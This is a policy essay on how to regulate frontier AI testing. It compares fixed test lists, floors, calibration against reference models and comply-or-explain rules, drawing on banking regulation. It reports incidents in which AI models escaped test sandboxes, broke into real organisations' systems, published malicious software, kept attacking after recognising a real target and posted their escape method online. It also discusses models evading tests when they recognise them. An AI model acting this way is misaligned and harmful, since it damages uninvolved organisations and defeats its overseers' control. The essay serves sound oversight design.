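Mythos Preview also raised the other problem, that of an ability no test covered. With little human help, it found previously unknown flaws in real software and in many cases wrote working attacks that used them. Anthropic restricted access to selected partners, who would use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

No official list had a test for hacking ability. China's standard had no test for malware, and the EU's code let developers choose their own cyberattack tests. OpenAI had thresholds for hacking ability, but Anthropic had reported in February that its Responsible Scaling Policy set no such thresholds at any level.

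Yet the same February document described a threat very close to what happened, in which AI could discover novel flaws and write attacks that used them, letting a poorly funded state operate like a leading cyber power. People had foreseen the ability in general terms, but they had no test that could measure it and no agreed response if it arrived.

The freedom to choose its own tests helped Anthropic here. It found that no public benchmark for writing attacks was hard enough, so it had the model look for unknown flaws in real software. Two harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared by May. Officials who could use only Cybench would have recorded a perfect score in April and learned very little. But Anthropic describes the restricted release as its own choice, and another company might have chosen differently.

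A broad legal duty can fill such a gap without naming a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 applies a separate framework, which the company uses to comply with California's law and the EU code. This one has two tiers for hacking. In September, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier but said the model was getting closer to the upper one, which covers models that can run whole operations alone and develop new methods of attack.

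### When the test became the danger

The testing itself then caused harm. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

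Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with an outside tester, they did. One model published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published its account, and neither had noticed the incidents.

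A score could not have revealed this, because a capture-the-flag test records only whether the model found the hidden text. Someone had to read what the model did along the way, and Anthropic did so only after a rival's disclosure. There had also been a warning in Anthropic's April report on Mythos Preview, which described an early version that a tester had told to escape from its test computer. The model gained broad internet access and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on public websites.

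Anthropic regards its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a model pursuing its own aims. That description seems fair for the open internet connection, but it is less reassuring about Opus 4.7, which recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and continued the attack.

### Starting from the failure

Banks use reverse stress tests to find dangers that their usual tests, which start with a scenario, leave out. A reverse stress test starts with the bank's failure and works back to what could have caused it. Britain's financial regulator began requiring such tests in 2010.

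At Northern Rock, a test of falling house prices would have estimated how many borrowers might default. A reverse test would have started with the bank unable to pay its depositors and worked backwards to how it could have run out of cash. Since the bank depended on financial markets for its funding, an obvious answer would have been that the markets stopped lending for a few weeks, and nobody would have needed to predict why.

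An AI developer could start by supposing that a model it is testing has attacked a real company. For that to happen, the model would need hacking tools, a route to the internet and enough time before anyone noticed. The developer would then check who controls each of these and how it would know if a control had failed. In its review, Anthropic concluded that checking all internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped expose the problem sooner. Neither step depends on predicting how capable a model will be, and Claude used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. OpenAI's case was harder because its models made their own route to the internet. A check for open connections would have missed that, though live monitoring might have caught it.

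The method still needs someone to imagine the failure, and it works best when the developer can remove one of the conditions the failure depends on. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, show mathematically that monitoring cannot replace prevention when a harmful action is irreversible and review comes too late to stop it. In their model, taking a dangerous option away from an AI system works however capable attackers become, whereas monitoring has to keep improving as attackers do. A developer can remove an option by disconnecting a test computer from the internet, but not from a model that people have already downloaded.

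### Why AI is harder to approve than a drug

Some proposals would require government approval before a frontier model's release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue that drug approval works because regulators know what they are approving and roughly what could go wrong. A drug is a particular molecule, and doctors have measured risks such as liver damage for decades. Many side effects are also common enough to show up in a large trial.

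Much less about frontier AI can be measured. Anyone with access may retrain a model or connect it to new tools, which can change its risks after approval. Experts can describe some harms, such as a major cyberattack, but can't reliably estimate their probability, a problem economists call Knightian uncertainty. Nobody has thought of other harms yet. Red-teaming doesn't solve this, because red-teamers mostly try what they can imagine, as the designers of stress tests did before 2008.

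This is a serious objection both to a pass mark that supposedly represents an acceptable level of risk and to audited justifications. An assessor required to weigh benefits against catastrophic risk, as under the FRONTIER Act, would need the same missing probability.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI, since better testing could bring AI closer to the conditions that make approval work for drugs. They also credit approval with giving a company a reason to test more when the regulator can block its product and demands more evidence than the company would.

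### Duties to search and duties to test

Without such pressure, a developer has little reason to look for new dangers at its own cost. If it finds one, it may have to delay a release or pay for more safeguards, while most of the benefit goes to the public. An open principle, like a fixed list, can therefore leave a danger unexamined. The EU code tries to prevent this by requiring developers to look for risks beyond the four it names.

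A duty to run listed tests is easier to enforce than a duty to search for unforeseen capabilities. An official can check whether the developer ran every test, including the ones it would rather avoid. A thorough search that finds nothing can look the same on paper as a half-hearted one. Even the FDA struggles to get companies to keep investigating. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

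The House bill's provision for revoking an assessor's licence over obsolete methods helps mainly with outdated tests. An assessor could keep every benchmark current without ever looking at how models behave during the tests.

A regulator could make a search easier to check by specifying how much searching the developer must do, instead of what it must find. It could require a certain number of days of open-ended testing on a version of the model without safeguards, and make the developer keep full records for outsiders to sample. Reading records can be quick. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

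Listed tests can also reveal behaviour their designers did not foresee. The AI Security Institute had planted no route into its hardest network, so the models that broke in found routes its designers had not intended. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that in another experiment, one model exploited a break-in that a different model had begun, which saved time and money. A company that only partly repairs the damage from one attack could therefore make the next one cheaper, and a test that gives every model a fresh system would not reveal this.

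## Can fixed tests and audited justifications be combined?

A government can combine the two by requiring a few common tests and still letting developers argue their own case for safety. The most important choice is what happens when the test results and the developer's case disagree. If safeguards follow the more worrying of the two, the system becomes harder to game. If developers may explain away the results of the common tests, a lot depends on who reads the explanations, and British experience with company boards suggests that often nobody reads them.

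### A few tests for everyone

The simplest combination is to require every developer to run a small set of common tests and report the results alongside those of its own tests. For example, a regulator could prescribe one test each for biology, chemistry, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. Each developer would run all five with the prescribed settings, publish the scores, and add any evaluations it considers better. If its own evidence was more reassuring than its score on a prescribed test, it would have to explain why.

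This makes developers' results comparable and gives an auditor scores from tests that the developer didn't choose. Mehta similarly proposes a reporting template for AI developers, modelled on Basel III's disclosure rules, which standardise what banks report but not how they manage risk. Officials would revise the template at least once a year and could change it faster if a new kind of danger appeared. Brundage and colleagues also want a standard audit process that leaves auditors free to choose their methods.

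The five public scores could still draw a developer's effort away from its own evaluations. Keeping the set small and attaching no automatic penalty to a bad score both limit the damage. But without a penalty, a developer could publish an alarming result and release the model anyway.

### A floor under the developer's argument

A floor requires certain safeguards after a poor result on a common test, whatever the developer argues. Basel's output floor similarly limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirements.

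Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each estimate what percentage of novices could complete a dangerous laboratory task with their model's help. The law requires strong safeguards if a developer's own estimate is 20% or more, or if the model scores 60% or more on a common biology test.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the common test | 68% | 52% |
| Developer's own estimate | 12% | 15% |
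| Safeguards required by the estimate alone | Basic | Basic |
| Safeguards required with the floor | Strong | Strong only if the estimate rises to 20% |

The floor changes what is required of Alder but not of Birch. If Alder had estimated 25%, the floor would have changed nothing for it either, because that estimate would already have required strong safeguards.

Whether the floor helps depends on the true figures, which nobody knows at the time. If 30% of novices would succeed with Alder's model, the floor has corrected an estimate that was much too low. But the model may have learned textbook answers without being much use in a laboratory. If the true figure is 8%, the floor penalises a safe model, and Alder pays for safeguards that also hinder legitimate biologists.

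Birch's model could be the dangerous one. Perhaps it is poor at exam questions but good at working out why an experiment failed, and 35% of novices would succeed with it. It scores below 60%, so the floor does not cover it, and an auditor would have to find the mistake in Birch's own estimate.

Lowering the floor to 50% would catch Birch, but also more safe models. Suppose four of the twenty models on the market are dangerous. A 60% floor catches three of them and two of the sixteen safe models, while a 50% floor catches all four and six safe ones. The lower floor therefore puts strong safeguards on five more models, which at, say, $20 million each would cost $100 million. If the fourth dangerous model has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, and the safeguards prevent it, the lower floor avoids an expected loss of $200 million and is worth having. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected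 loss is only $50 million and the higher floor is better. Nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 0.5% one, so setting the floor is partly a political decision about how much risk to accept.

A regulator could let Alder apply to have the strong safeguards lifted after an independent trial with real novices. That would reduce the harm to safe models, as long as the safeguards stayed on during the trial. If applications became routine, though, developers and their supervisors would also end up arguing over the floor.

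A floor can also apply to one part of a developer's calculation. Mehta's measure of the damage a model could do multiplies the model's training computation by its autonomy and its reach, both scored from 0 to 1. A very capable model in a sealed environment has almost no reach, so it would score close to zero, even though someone could connect it to the company's systems the next day. Mehta therefore sets a minimum value for reach. A model with training computation of 100, autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.01 would score 0.8, but a minimum reach of 0.1 raises its score to 8.

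### Testing the developers' methods

Alder's estimate of 12% and Birch's of 15% are hard to compare because each company used its own method. A regulator could find out how lenient the methods are by having every developer apply its method to the same reference models, as the Basel Committee did when it asked banks to assess one hypothetical portfolio. Models that anyone can download would be convenient for this.

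| Reference model | Median estimate of all developers | Alder's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% | 5% |
| Model 2 | 20% | 11% |
| Model 3 | 40% | 19% |

Alder's method gives about half the usual figure. If the regulator doubles Alder's estimate for Alder's own model, the estimate becomes 24%, and Alder needs strong safeguards even without a floor. Before doubling it, the regulator should ask Alder to explain the difference, since Alder may have found a flaw in everyone else's method.

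A serious weakness of this design is that a developer loses nothing by being honest about a reference model. German banks understated risk on loans where a low estimate saved them capital, but not on loans where it made no difference. An AI developer could likewise apply its method strictly to the reference models and generously to its own. To prevent this, the regulator could require a written protocol detailed enough for an outside team to apply to the developer's model.

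As with the banks, the median may also be wrong, and developers may copy each other. A regulator could partly address this by building a reference model whose abilities it already knows. For example, it could train a model to hide a hacking ability whenever it recognises a test, then see which developers find the ability. A method that misses the planted ability is clearly inadequate, but one that finds it may still miss abilities that arise in other ways.

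### Comply or explain

Under the fourth design, the regulator lists a metric, and a developer must either use it or publish its reasons for using something else. Developers could then stop using an outdated test before officials replaced it. The EU's code of practice already works much like this.

Britain has applied the same idea to company boards for over thirty years. The UK Corporate Governance Code contains specific provisions, for example on how many directors should be independent of management. A listed company follows each provision or explains why it doesn't, and shareholders decide whether the explanation is good enough.

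Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate governance in the UK*, studied 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. They found that compliance with the UK's corporate governance code rose, but that companies departing from it often gave standard explanations. An earlier version of the study (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2005) gives figures for eight provisions. Average compliance rose from 77% to 91%. Companies gave no reason for 17% of their departures, and for most provisions only about two departures in ten came with a reason specific to the company. The other explanations were general. Reuters, for instance, had not named a senior independent director because it considered one "unnecessary at present". GlaxoSmithKline gave a better explanation, that long notice periods for executives helped to protect its intellectual property.

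These figures may flatter the companies, because the researchers counted any specific, checkable reason as good without asking whether it made business sense.

Shareholders seem to have paid little attention to these explanations. Companies tended to repeat the same one every year until they switched to full compliance. The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions with a poor explanation or none, and its shareholders apparently didn't object until it began issuing profit warnings in 2004. Yet a bad explanation was a useful warning sign, since shares in companies that complied fully or gave specific reasons returned about 5% a year more than shares in the others. If many investors had been reading the explanations, they would probably have traded on this difference until it shrank.

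Later reviews are mixed. *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012) cites a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, in which half of the large listed companies in the FTSE 350 index reported full compliance. Two-thirds of the others explained their departures in meaningful detail. That is a much better result than in the earlier study, although the two studies may have judged detail differently.

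The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which maintains the code, has since found that some companies depart from it without saying so. In its *Corporate Governance Review 2020* (2020), 58 of 100 companies claimed full compliance, but 43 of them had not shown that their directors' pension contributions matched those of other staff or soon would, as the code required. *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting* (2026) again describes companies that claimed full compliance despite a clear departure. It also quotes an explanation for keeping a non-independent chair, which said only that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively".

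Hidden departures make the official counts hard to interpret. The number of companies disclosing a departure fell from 73 in 2022 to 25 in 2025, according to the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025). It then rose to 39 out of 100 in 2026, the first year of reporting under a revised code, and explanations still varied in quality (FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026)). The FRC welcomes departures with good explanations, so a rise could mean that companies are being more honest or that more of them are ignoring the code.

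An AI regulator could avoid some of these problems by judging the explanations itself and treating a missing one as a violation. It could adapt the FRC's advice on what an explanation should include. A developer that drops the listed biology test would explain why the test doesn't suit its model, what it used instead, what the replacement might miss and when it expects to return to the listed test. Some of this would have to stay confidential, because a detailed account of what a model can do for a weapon maker might be dangerous. The public would then be even less able than British shareholders to judge the explanation.

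Arcot and colleagues also suggest a way to decide when flexibility has stopped being useful. They compare how often companies give specific reasons for departing from a provision with how often they give none. Two provisions on board composition had compliance rates of 98% and 95%, and the few companies that departed from them gave poor explanations, so making those provisions compulsory would have done little harm. An AI regulator that planned to start with principles and add rules later could use the same comparison to choose which tests to make mandatory.

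### What government testers could supply

Someone has to write the common tests, choose the reference models and replace both as they become outdated. Government testers already have some of what this requires. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced a programme in July that will grade models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risk, through a partnership with CAISI (FedScoop, 2026, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). Britain's AI Security Institute could contribute its simulated company networks. A common set of tests for hacking and chemistry therefore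 looks feasible fairly soon, but loss of control is harder because few tests cover it.

The American body is short of money and stability. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader. It has also stopped publishing its research, and former officials say the government asked it to report informally to a White House office. The think tank IFP puts its operating budget at $15 million. One good biology test, if it cost $10 million to develop, would use up most or all of a year's budget. Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the center in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year (FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

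More money would not give CAISI authority. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no law sets out the center's current responsibilities. Obernolte's bill would put them into law, and a House committee advanced it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But in the text published by the House Science Committee (2026), agreements with developers remain voluntary. A developer could still refuse to take part, and the center could not impose safeguards after a bad result.

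Britain's institute is in a stronger position in practice than the American center, because it has far more technical staff and still publishes results. But it too tests closed models by agreement with their developers, and it has no legal power to demand a model or block a release. The European Commission has both powers, although it has to buy some of its tests from outside.

These limits affect the four designs differently. Governments could start calibration now with models that anyone can download, if the developers agreed to take part. They could also run common tests on those models without the developers' permission. A floor needs a law and an agency that can enforce it, and a comply-or-explain rule needs enough specialists to recognise a bad explanation. If government provides the assurance at first, as Americans for Responsible Innovation wants, the United States will have to build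 most of that capacity.

Officials would also have to be open about their methods, because outsiders can't tell whether a common test is fair or out of date without knowing what it involves. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

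### Twice the cost and two things to game

One objection to a combined regime is that it makes developers pay for two systems and lets them game both. The cost of testing is minor for the largest developers, since a company that already runs dozens of evaluations can add five more fairly cheaply. The safeguards and delays that follow a bad result cost much more. The extra testing would burden small developers more, so a law could exempt them or have a government laboratory run the common tests for free.

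How the law combines two checks determines whether they are easier to game than one. Suppose each check misses 30% of dangerous models and wrongly restricts 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

| How the checks combine | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models restricted |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 30% | 10% |
| The stricter result counts, as with a floor | 9% | 19% |
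| The developer may rely on either, as with lax comply or explain | 51% | 1% |

If fixed tests serve as a floor, a developer has to get past both the tests and the audit of its justification. A comply-or-explain rule lets the developer choose whichever is easier, unless the regulator rejects poor explanations, so a combined regime can be weaker than either tests or audits alone.

The 9% figure is optimistic because a model that recognises when it is being tested may evade both checks. The checks would share fewer faults if different people ran them using different kinds of evidence, such as exam questions for one and a trial with volunteers for the other.

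A good score on the common tests could also lead auditors to investigate less thoroughly, and a developer could cite it whenever someone questioned its own methods. To discourage this, legislators could specify that passing the common tests creates no presumption of safety. European law, by contrast, presumes that developers who follow a harmonised standard comply with the requirements it covers.
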